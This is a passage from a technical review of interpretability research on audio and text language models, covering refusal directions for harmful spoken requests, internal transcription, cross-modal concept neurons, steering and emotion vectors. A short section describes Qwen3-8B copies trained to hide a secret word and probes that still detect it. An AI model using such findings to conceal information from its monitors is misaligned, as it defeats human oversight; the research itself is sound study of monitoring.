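The text and speech directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. If the requests differed only along the speech direction, and the score depended only on that direction and in proportion to it, removing the text direction would produce 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58, of the effect. The measured value is 0.99, so the text direction must also capture something relevant that the speech direction misses. As with the steering vectors for pictures, cosine similarity doesn't reliably predict how well a direction transfers.

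### Decodable at every layer, used at some

Foo and Lee also compared where a probe can detect the concept with where the model depends on it. The direction separated harmful from harmless speech with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every layer of the language model they tested. But removing it changed the refusal score by only 0.10 at an early layer, compared with 7.10 at the middle layer. The AUROC, which was nearly the same at both layers, would not have revealed this roughly 70-fold difference.

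The early information may still matter. When the researchers removed the directions from a block of early and middle layers at once, the score changed by 6.01. Later layers may be able to restore what is removed from a single layer, but the block included a layer with a large effect of its own, so the test can't settle this.

The second lesson comes from the harmless examples, which Foo and Lee had generated from templates, while the harmful requests were naturally worded commands. The direction could therefore partly represent sentence form, which would also help explain the near-perfect AUROC. When they refitted it using naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at the middle layer fell by about three quarters, from 7.10 to 1.79. The early layer still had almost no effect (0.03), so the difference between the layers remained.

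As another control, Foo and Lee fitted directions that separated one set of harmless requests from another. The average effect over eight such splits was 0.47, but the largest was 1.89, so even the effect of 1.79 is not clearly due to harmfulness. They therefore describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harm.

This also affects the transfer results, because the ratios of 0.99 and 0.73 come from the original pairs with templates. A request has the same sentence form whether it is typed or read aloud, so sentence form could account for part of the transfer. Repeating the measurement with the refitted direction would show how much transfer remains.

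To test whether the direction depends on particular words, the researchers reworded 47 requests, keeping only versions that preserved the intent and shared less than 30% of their words with the original. They fitted the direction on 541 other pairs. Its effect on the reworded speech was 0.75 times its effect on the original speech (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.84), so it can't just be a detector for a fixed list of words.

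### An internal transcript

The main rival account is that the model turns speech into something like written words and then processes them like typed text. A probe fitted on typed text would then work on speech because the speech has become an internal transcript. The model would need only one concept, attached to words, and a way of getting from sounds to words.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found signs of such a transcript in models that nobody had trained to transcribe. The training sentences switched between written words and units of speech, and the models only had to predict what came next. The researchers applied the logit lens to the speech positions. In their best model, the spoken word was among the ten most probable tokens for 62% of words, and a linear probe recovered 88%. These measures are generous because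 a word counted if it appeared at any layer and any position in its recording. Even so, words of similar frequency that weren't spoken scored much lower.

The transcript depended on how the model was trained. In models that the researchers trained for comparison, the logit lens recovered 49% of words when the model had learned first from text and then from mixed sentences. It recovered 4% without the mixed sentences and 2% without the earlier training on text. Some mistakes resemble the spoken words in sound but not in meaning, as one would expect if the model were assembling words from sounds. While a voice says "white", the model's activations first point to "why", and "lime" can come out as "line". But the researchers chose these examples by eye, and they didn't test whether the models use the transcript.

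Billa (2026) tested this in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. He found the 159 directions that best predicted the first word of the transcript and removed them at nine layers at once. As a control, he removed 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on spoken questions.

| Model | Directions removed | News topics | Sentiment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
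| Ultravox | None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 |
| Ultravox | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ultravox | Random | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Random | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text. But guessing would score about 50% on the sentiment task, so the scores of zero suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers, as InternVL seemed to on spatial questions. Billa kept removing the directions while the models wrote their answers, which may have destroyed their ability to write rather than to understand speech. Removing the directions only at the audio positions would be a better test.

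Billa also compared each model with a pipeline in which the speech recogniser Whisper writes a transcript and the same underlying language model answers from it. Ultravox and its pipeline agreed closely on news topics (a kappa of 0.93), and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Internal transcription would explain this agreement, but it isn't the only possible explanation. In 81% of those shared errors, the transcript was correct and the language model still chose the wrong topic, so any route that delivered the content of the speech to that language model might lead to the same mistakes.

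A more direct test used the logit lens to read words from Ultravox's last layer, then gave them to a separate copy of its language model. For news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (0.94), although only about a third of the words it received were in the true transcript. A few words such as "football" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, and the copy was right only 51.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox. So Ultravox must have had information about the speech that these words didn't contain. It could be a fuller transcript that the logit lens can't read, or something other than words.

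Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% on a set of reasoning tasks when the questions were typed and 59.9% when they were spoken. If the model simply transcribed speech and then treated it as typed text, the two scores should differ only because of transcription errors. A pipeline that transcribed the speech first scored 67.4%. The gap between typed and spoken questions was largest on puzzles about who is telling the truth, where the model scored 89.6% on typed questions and 52.0% on spoken ones.

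The model's activations for speech and text were most similar in the middle layers, but its preference for the right answer over the wrong ones diverged between the two forms in the late layers. When it answered a question correctly in only one form, the preference was stronger in that form. The later layers can therefore use speech and text differently even when the middle-layer activations are very similar. Hsu and colleagues found much weaker similarity in Qwen2-Audio, which also agreed less with its matched pipeline in Billa's study. The idea that a model transcribes speech internally may fit some models much better than others.

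### What speech adapters pass on

The adapter, the small network between the audio encoder and the language model, may be where a model starts to turn speech into text. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) took the adapter's output vectors in three models and found the token closest to each vector in the language model's vocabulary.

In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the nearest tokens often gave the English meaning of the speech, even when the speaker used another language. For the French sentence "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), the vectors for "mort" were close to "die" and those for "mardi" were close to "Sunday". A plain transcription error would be unlikely to turn "mardi" into the English name of the wrong day. Both models use encoders from Whisper, a model trained to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe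 it.

Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder was trained only to transcribe, and its adapter mostly passed on sounds. The French word "possible" came out as fragments that included "PO" and "base". The language model would have to combine these fragments itself.

The method could account for at most about half of the words, and it was lenient, counting a word as a match in sound if the tokens contained more than half of its sounds in the right order. Still, the results suggest that "transcript" is too narrow a term for what some adapters deliver. A French recording of "chien" may reach the language model as something close to the English word "dog". This would be a form of internal naming, like the object names researchers have read from image tokens.

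Models also lose much of what distinguishes speech from text. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, used recordings of people with a hand in warm or painfully cold water. The speakers read neutral sentences aloud and stated how much pain they felt. Seven models could tell pain from no pain in 89.1% to 99.7% of cases when the speakers stated their pain level, but did no better than guessing on the neutral sentences, where only the voice could reveal pain.

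A probe on the first block of Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder detected pain in the neutral sentences with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy then declined through the encoder and the language model. For the stated ratings, accuracy rose to nearly 100% within the encoder and stayed there. The neutral sentences are another case where a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use in its answers. The results also mean that the layers where typed-text probes transfer best contain mostly the content of the words and little of the voice.

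For many tasks, a model needs only the words. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a speech model that receives a transcript along with separate vectors for tone and rhythm. A version without those vectors did almost as well on questions about content, but the average score on questions about the speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8% to 38.1%.

### Why rewording is not enough

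The reworded requests in Foo and Lee's study don't count against internal transcription, because a reworded recording has a transcript too. The model could transcribe the new words internally and apply the same feature it uses for typed text, and a good text feature should recognise a request however it is worded. Rewording tests whether the feature depends on particular words, not how speech reaches it. The direction in this test also seems to have come from speech, so the test didn't involve a change from typed text to speech. The human recordings of new questions in the study by He and colleagues have the same limitation, because those questions can also be transcribed.

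If the model transcribes speech internally, the transfer would be just as useful. A monitor fitted on typed text could still work on speech, and the concept it detects could be real. But speech would add little to the evidence from typed text, since both would reach the concept through words.

Better evidence could come from spoken descriptions that never name the concept, or from sounds that contain no label word, which *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) includes. Researchers could also use ordinary speech, remove information about words at the audio positions, and check whether a typed-text probe for dogs still works. They would have to remove only what distinguishes "dog" from "hound", because removing everything that identifies the word "dog" would also remove the concept, however the model had reached it.

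## Sounds that never contain the word

A recording of a dog barking has no words to transcribe, so a model can't recognise it by turning speech into text. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin and colleagues tested whether models process such sounds with some of the same neurons they use for typed sentences about them. For instance, they compared recordings of angry voices with the sentence "The speaker feels angry".

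They covered four attributes: animals (nine labels), emotions (five), the speaker's gender (two) and spoken languages (eight). For each attribute they used 500 clips with multiple-choice questions from the benchmark in *SAKURA* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), and wrote five typed sentences for each label. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

### When the words give the answer away

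To test how well a transcript alone would do, Yang and colleagues had Whisper transcribe each clip and a language model answer from the text. The model was right 30.8% of the time for animals and 21.4% for emotions, where guessing would give 25%. For spoken languages it was right 93.6% of the time, because a transcript of French speech is in French. The spoken-language results are therefore open to the same objection as typed-text probes that work on ordinary speech.

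Words can also reveal an emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors had read in different emotional tones. The model identified the emotion from the audio 34.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On recordings whose words matched the tone, it scored 36.6% from the audio and 36.4% from the transcript alone, so a correct answer on those recordings is weak evidence that the model used the tone. In SAKURA, 57% of the emotion transcripts are fixed sentences that actors read in several emotions. The rest are dialogue from a television series, which can hint at the emotion.

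Some models hardly use tone. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) played models the same sentences in seven speaking styles. Qwen2.5-Omni named the style correctly 53.7% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%, while random guessing would score 14.3%. For "Go to hell!", Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni is therefore a much better place to look for neurons that respond to an angry voice.

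### Finding neurons that respond to both

A feed-forward block computes a long list of numbers, each of which sets how strongly the block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream. Lin and colleagues treat each of these numbers as a neuron. Qwen2.5-Omni has 18,944 of them in each of its 28 layers, or 530,432 in all. For each label, the researchers selected neurons as follows:

1. Play the model the clips with that label, and average each neuron's value over the audio tokens and then over the clips.
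2. Subtract the neuron's average value for the attribute's other labels.
3. Rank the neurons from all layers together and keep the top k.
4. Do the same with the typed sentences, and find the neurons that are in both lists.

The subtraction removes neurons that are active whatever the label. A neuron that averages 50 for every emotion scores 0, while one that averages 3 for angry voices and 1 for the others scores 2.

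The researchers chose k on a separate set of clips to maximize the overlap, and the best value was 100 or 200 in every case. Suppose k is 100 and the lists for angry voices and for sentences about anger share 30 neurons. Together they contain 170 different neurons, so their Jaccard index is 30/170, or 0.18. This is close to Qwen2.5-Omni's average for emotions, 0.174. Random pairs of lists this size would average about 0.0001.

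Much of this overlap isn't specific to the label. Mismatched pairs, such as angry voices and sentences about happiness, averaged 0.113, or about 20 shared neurons, compared with 30 for matching pairs. Related emotions may share some neurons. The subtraction also doesn't adjust for how much each neuron's value varies, so a highly variable neuron could appear in several lists. The contrast was clearer for animals, where matching pairs in Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 0.245 and mismatched pairs 0.093. For animals, emotions and languages, matching pairs overlapped significantly more than mismatched ones in all three models. Gender has too few labels for this test.

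### Why cosine similarity misses most of the match

Earlier evidence that sounds and text share a representation came from cosine similarity. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave the audio model SALMONN 1,000 sounds and found that its activations for the sounds were more similar to those for the right labels, such as "duck quacking", than to those for other labels.

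Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in similarity comes from such matches. They computed the cosine similarity between every audio label and every text label, then split the variance in this grid into parts due to matching labels, labels that are similar to everything in the other modality, and noise. They did the same with the Jaccard overlaps. The table gives the percentage of variance due to matching labels, first for cosine similarity and then for neuron overlap.

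| Model | Animal | Emotion | Gender | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.7 / 70 | 0.9 / 25 | 0.2 / 76 | 0.2 / 55 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 9.7 / 67 | 1.1 / 45 | <0.1 / 69 | 0.4 / 59 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.1 / 9 | 1.6 / 52 | 1.9 / 92 | 0.1 / 10 |

The share was higher for neuron overlap in all twelve cases. The gender figures are less informative than the others because a two-by-two grid of labels leaves no variance for noise.

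Cosine similarity does badly because it includes every entry of the activations, so a few large entries unrelated to the label can dominate it. Suppose the average activations are (100, 2, 0) for angry voices, (100, 3, 0) for sentences about anger and (100, 0, 3) for sentences about happiness. The angry voices then have a cosine of 1.000 with the sentences about anger and 0.999 with those about happiness. Without the first entry, the cosines would be 1 and 0. In the real grids, labels that were similar to everything accounted for 88% to 100% of the variance.

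Researchers had already found such entries in text-only language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that in two late layers of XLNet, one entry out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine between random words. The entries that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few huge values in LLaMA2-7B that hardly changed with the input. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their averages made no difference, so they act as constants.

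The comparison in the table changes two things at once, though. The cosine uses the raw averages, while the neuron lists come from averages with the other labels subtracted. Subtraction alone may recover much of the match, as it did for pictures and sentences in UniAR. Researchers would have to compute the cosine after the subtraction to find out whether selecting individual neurons adds anything. The results are good evidence against using raw cosines, but they don't show that the match is confined to a few neurons.

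### Steering what the model hears

To test whether the shared neurons affect recognition, Lin and colleagues steered them with values taken only from typed sentences. They played the model a clip with a different label, or silence or noise, and shifted the target label's shared neurons:

new value = old value + λ × (average for target's sentences − average for clip's sentences)

For a silent clip, the second average came from sentences such as "This audio contains complete silence." If a neuron averages 4 on sentences about happiness and 1 on sentences about silence, steering with λ = 2 adds 6 to its value.

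The researchers counted how often the model chose the target label, and compared the shared neurons with five random sets of the same size. The table shows the number of labels for which the shared neurons did significantly better than the random sets.

| Model | Animal | Emotion | Gender | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 18 of 24 |
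| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 24 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 24 |

That makes 42 of 72 labels. In one of the strongest cases, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for 20% of silent clips without steering and for all of them with it. The best random set reached 45%, so a model is easy to push towards an answer when the audio gives it no evidence.

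### Switching the shared neurons off

The researchers also set increasing numbers of the shared neurons for all of an attribute's labels to zero, and recorded how many it took for accuracy to fall by more than a tenth of its original value and stay down. The first number in each cell is for the attribute itself and the second is for the other three attributes.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
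|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve cases, recognition of the attribute declined before recognition of the others. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is fragile, because it held in only 39% of repetitions with resampled clips. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off less than 1% of the neurons was enough to cause a loss of one tenth. That loss leaves most of the ability intact, so recognition seems to depend only partly on these neurons.

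*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) found a similar dependence on neurons selected from audio alone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the 0.5% of neurons most specific to an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by about 12 to 15 points and on the others by less than 2. Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Lin and colleagues add the link to text, since switching off the shared neurons did about as much damage as switching off the same number of the most audio-specific ones.

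The effects were weaker in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which differs from the other two models in several ways. It gives its language model a Whisper transcript along with the audio. When the clip is speech, the transcript is in the language being spoken, which may counteract the steering and explain why it worked for only one of the eight languages. The transcript can't explain the poor results for animals, because it was empty for 94% of those clips. The developers also kept the language model's weights frozen, as in Freeze-Omni, which may have weakened the effects. But steering worked for four of the five emotions, so freezing the weights doesn't always prevent sharing.

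### A shared concept or a push towards the answer

All the typed sentences about happiness contain "happy" or a form of it, and so does one answer option. A neuron could therefore get into both lists because it makes the model more likely to answer "happy". Steering it would then change the answer without changing how the model represents the sound.

The location of the neurons makes this plausible. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 48% to 73% of the shared neurons for each emotion are in the last quarter of the layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features in a text model's early layers mostly detect patterns in the input, while those in late layers mostly promote particular output words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering worked only in late layers, where the direction lines up with the output vocabulary.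 *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the output stops depending on the input if the steering is strong enough. Answering "happy" for every silent clip could be an example.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, saw such a push in the same three models and Phi-4. They added a direction for a tone of voice at the position where the model answers. This biased the answers towards that tone in general but didn't selectively restore the correct ones.

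Lin and colleagues report several results that count against the simplest version of this objection:

- **Option letters.** The models answered with a letter, and the options were in random order, so making the word "happy" more likely would not by itself select the right letter. A response that spelled out "happy" would have counted as a failure.
- **Synonyms.** When the researchers replaced "angry" with "furious" and the other emotions with similar synonyms, they found largely the same neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni (a Jaccard index of 0.52 to 0.53). Switching these off did nearly as much damage to emotion recognition.
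- **Audio tokens only.** When they steered Qwen2.5-Omni only at the audio tokens, the shared neurons still beat all five random sets for every emotion, with 54% to 82% of their original lead. The model again answered "happy" for every silent clip, compared with at most 30% for the random sets.
- **Random neurons from the same layers.** The lead over random sets hardly changed when these had the same number of neurons in each layer as the shared set.

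The test on audio tokens is the most informative because steering there can't act directly on the position where the model writes its answer. The change must have reached later positions from the audio tokens. But what reached them could still be something like the typed label, which the model then matched to an option. Audio tokens may contain the names of sounds, just as image tokens can contain the names of objects. The synonyms don't rule this out, since "furious" may activate the same label as "angry".

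The random sets are also a weak comparison for this purpose, because few random neurons, even in late layers, will have much to do with happiness. A better control would steer neurons specific to sentences about happiness but not to happy voices. If they worked just as well, the overlap with audio would not explain the effect. The researchers could also reverse the test by taking the shift from recordings and applying it while the model reads typed text.

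Another test asks a question whose answer isn't the label. Wu and colleagues played animal sounds to SALMONN and asked "Is this animal a mammal?" At one layer, they subtracted the vocabulary vector for the animal's name and added the vector for a different animal's name. Swapping a mammal for a non-mammal made "yes" less likely, and the reverse made it more likely. Making the new name a more likely output can't alone explain this change, so the model used the name to work out its answer. But because the researchers inserted the name, the test doesn't show that the model, on its own, represents a bark with the vector for "dog".

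SAKURA contains questions that would allow a similar test of the shared neurons. One asks which physical feature fits the animal in the recording, with answers such as "claws" or "hooves". If steering the neurons for "cat" made a model choose "claws" for a cow's moo, the neurons would have to do more than make the answer "cat" more likely. A failure would be harder to interpret, because models often can't answer these questions even without steering. When Qwen2-Audio-Instruct had identified an animal correctly, it answered 62.2% of the follow-up questions correctly from the sound, compared with 75.7% from a caption that named the animal.

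## Descriptions that never name the concept

In the experiments on sounds, every typed sentence about happiness contained "happy" or a form of it. Researchers can remove that clue by describing the concept without naming it. This is the most direct check on whether a probe merely detects a word, because the input is still typed text and only the wording changes. Ordinary rewording, as in the tests on spoken requests, is a less strict check because it can leave the most revealing word in place.

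A description that never names the concept can still contain words associated with it. "Bark" and "leash" often appear near "dog", so a probe could learn to respond to all three words and pass the test by recognising vocabulary rather than the concept.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They computed each vector as follows:

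1. Have the model write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion, 12 for each of 100 topics.
2. Run the stories through the model and average the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results over the emotion's 1,200 stories and subtract the average over the different emotions.
4. Project out the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to cover half of that variation.

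The model was instructed never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The vectors therefore come from descriptions that don't name the emotion.

To test the model's emotion vectors, the researchers wrote 12 user messages that each suggest one emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, a user with no savings has received an eviction notice. The researchers compared the model's activation just before its reply with the vectors for the 12 emotions, and the similarities were clearly highest for the matching pairs. But 12 messages are a small test, and some contain strong hints, such as the one for "guilty", which ends with "I feel terrible".

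The vector for "loving" was active for all 12 messages, probably because the model was preparing a sympathetic reply. In separate conversations, the vectors' activity during the reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity just before it and at 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message. A measurement taken just before the reply therefore reflects what the model is about to write as well as what it has read.

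The vectors also influence the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to compute Elo ratings, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### Changing only a number

A stricter test keeps the wording fixed and changes a single number. In one template, a user reports taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rises to dangerous levels. The other words stay the same, so they can't explain the change.

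Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model's layers on a similar message, in which the user feels great, has just taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, and wants help getting more. The early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that differs. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. Because the message is worded cheerfully, vocabulary is an even less likely explanation.

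Other comparisons showed a similar change between early and late layers. At the emotion word, early layers responded about equally to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but late layers showed almost no response to the negated version. When the text named two people's emotions and later referred to one of them as "her", the representation of that person's emotion became active again only in later layers, much like the human neurons that fired at a pronoun.

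In the early layers, these vectors behave much like word detectors, and later layers combine the words into a meaning. It is therefore useful to check at which layer a probe reaches its full score. If it does so in the early layers, it may well be detecting vocabulary.

### How much the vocabulary gives away

Banning the emotion word from a story leaves many other clues to the emotion. Three of the five sample stories for "calm" in the study's appendix contain the word "steady", and two of the five for "surprised" describe someone's jaw going slack. A probe could learn these habits of the writer.

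Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much can be inferred from such clues without a language model. The method uses static word vectors, each a fixed summary of the words that tend to appear near a given word. Averaging a story's word vectors ignores word order and context, which makes it a bag-of-words baseline.

Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written them from the same prompt Anthropic used. The replication discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion, so researchers need to check the texts even when the prompt forbids naming the emotion.

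Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion from some of the stories and tested it on stories about new topics. A second set of directions used only the static vectors for the emotion words. Guessing would be 8.3% accurate.

| Static vectors | AUROC, directions from stories | AUROC, directions from emotion words | Accuracy, from stories | Accuracy, from emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
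| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

The directions derived from emotion words did surprisingly well on stories that don't contain those words. Barenholtz also tested human-written comments about 27 emotions. Excluding every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01, so most of the signal came from other words.

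These stories had a different author from Anthropic's, so the scores don't show how much Claude's vectors depend on vocabulary. They do show that a probe's ability to sort such stories by emotion is weak evidence of a concept. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't test Anthropic's results from changing a number or from steering. Those results are therefore the stronger part of Anthropic's case.

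Wang and colleagues' control task, which uses random labels, can reveal that a probe has memorised individual words, but not that a description gives the concept away through related words. A probe that relies on what "leash", "bark" and "kennel" have in common would do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it would pass the control.

### Repairing a leaky description

A bag-of-words model can distinguish descriptions of two concepts even when neither concept is named. Suppose researchers compare dogs with cats using the sentences "It barked when he picked up the leash" and "It purred when he picked up the brush". Each word gets a score for how much more often it appears near "dog" than near "cat", say 0.9 for "barked", 0.8 for "leash", −0.8 for "purred" and 0 for the rest. Each sentence has eight words, so the average score is 1.7 / 8 = 0.21 for the dog sentence and −0.8 / 8 =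 −0.10 for the cat sentence.

Replacing the revealing words only partly solves the problem. "It made a noise when he picked up the strap" has weaker clues, but "strap" may still be closer to "dog" than to "cat", and the sentence barely describes a dog any more. A better repair uses the same words for both animals and changes only their order:

- **Dog:** "Of the two pets, this is the one that chased the other up a tree."
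- **Cat:** "Of the two pets, this is the one that the other chased up a tree."

Any score based on word counts is now the same for both sentences, so the baseline does no better than chance. A probe could still learn to separate the chaser from the chased instead of the dog from the cat. To rule this out, the researchers would need other pairs that reverse the roles, such as "the one that the other scratched on the nose" for the dog and "the one that scratched the other on the nose" for the cat.

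These descriptions identify an animal less certainly than a definition would, so researchers should also ask people to name the animal and drop the pairs that people get wrong. They should ask the model to name it too, but in a separate run. If they ask for the name while recording activations, the probe may pick up the answer.

### From named to unnamed emotions

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested transfer between two sets of texts about the same eight emotions, one with emotion words and one without. The first set was 80 crowdsourced descriptions of emotional events. The second was 96 short scenes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote for the study. One scene describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn. The table shows the AUROC for telling the emotions apart at each model's best layer.

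| Model | Fitted and tested without emotion words | Fitted with, tested without | Fitted without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

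Probes fitted on texts with emotion words did worse on the name-free scenes than probes fitted on those scenes, but far better than chance. They therefore depended partly on the emotion words, especially in the smallest models. Probes fitted on the name-free scenes transferred better to the texts with emotion words, which Keeman takes as a sign that name-free texts yield a purer emotion signal. But the texts with emotion words may be easier to classify, since probes fitted and tested on them scored at least 0.999. The two sets also differ in author and style, so the emotion words may not account for the whole drop.

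Keeman argues that vocabulary can't explain the results, because a search for listed emotion words found almost none in the scenes. Barenholtz's results show that this check is too weak, because "urn" suggests grief without being on any list of emotion words.

A simpler probe, which only separated emotional scenes from neutral ones, reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Keeman ruled out the possibility that the probe was merely detecting vividness by showing that it classified none of 24 vivid but neutral stories as emotional. Still, if these models resemble Claude, we would expect word associations to produce success this early.

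*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) extends the design to 480 texts, with matched pairs, two levels of intensity and more vivid stories without emotion. Researchers could run a bag-of-words baseline on these texts to check whether the matching removed the clues in the vocabulary.

### From a definition to a word

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLaMA3-70B could name 1,854 everyday objects from their definitions. Each prompt began with a few examples, each made up of a description, an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. For "Earth's natural satellite", the model should write "moon".

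The model gave the right word for 79.51% of the descriptions after one example and 89.45% after 24. The researchers also tried to mislead it by including the test description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead. Shuffling the words of a description made the model's answers worse, so it was using the order of the words as well as the words themselves.

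Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer. They measured how similar each object's activation was to every other object's, and compared the resulting grid with the one from 120 examples. The rank correlation between the grids was 0.800 with one example and 0.970 with 24. The relations between objects therefore stayed much the same whichever examples came first.

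The activations also assigned objects to the right one of 23 categories 90.64% of the time, compared with 77.86% for fastText vectors. But those vectors came from the objects' names, so they aren't a bag-of-words baseline for the descriptions. Definitions often state the category, so averaging the fastText vectors of a definition's words might do much better than 77.86%.

Another test used the activations to predict which of three pictured objects people had chosen as the odd one out. The predictions were correct 52.41% of the time. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 68%. The predictions were least accurate when people relied mainly on colour or texture, so a probe fitted on descriptions may transfer poorly to photographs when a concept depends on those properties.

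### Models that hide a word

A model can also be trained to avoid the name. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some copies gave clues and others refused to. They filtered the training clues for plurals, possessives and compounds of the secret word, which should catch leaks such as "moonlight".

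Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes to identify a model's secret from five options, using one combination of training and prompting, and tested them under the others. In one prompting condition, the model replied with a fixed phrase such as "I understand", so its wording could not reveal the secret. They report that the probes transferred across many of the conditions. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

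But each copy had only one secret word, so a probe might detect the copy instead of the word. A related probe was at least 98% accurate even when the prompts were unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". Transfer from copies that gave clues to copies that refused is better evidence that the probe detects the word, but both kinds had trained on the same clues and may share other traces of them. A clearer test would run the probe on the original Qwen3-8B while it reads a description of the moon that doesn't name it.

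### When the model supplies the name

Even when a description has no leaks, the model can name the concept internally, which gives the probe a word to detect. Models can represent a word without writing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In certain layers, the activations on the sentence moved towards the vector for that word. However, the instructions contained the word, so this doesn't show that models come up with names on their own when they read descriptions.

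Emotion vectors give some reason to suspect that a description can evoke a concept's name without using it. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector for "desperate" and found that the word it promoted most was "desperate", although the prompt had banned that word from the stories used to compute the vector. The vector for "angry" likewise promoted "anger" and "angry".

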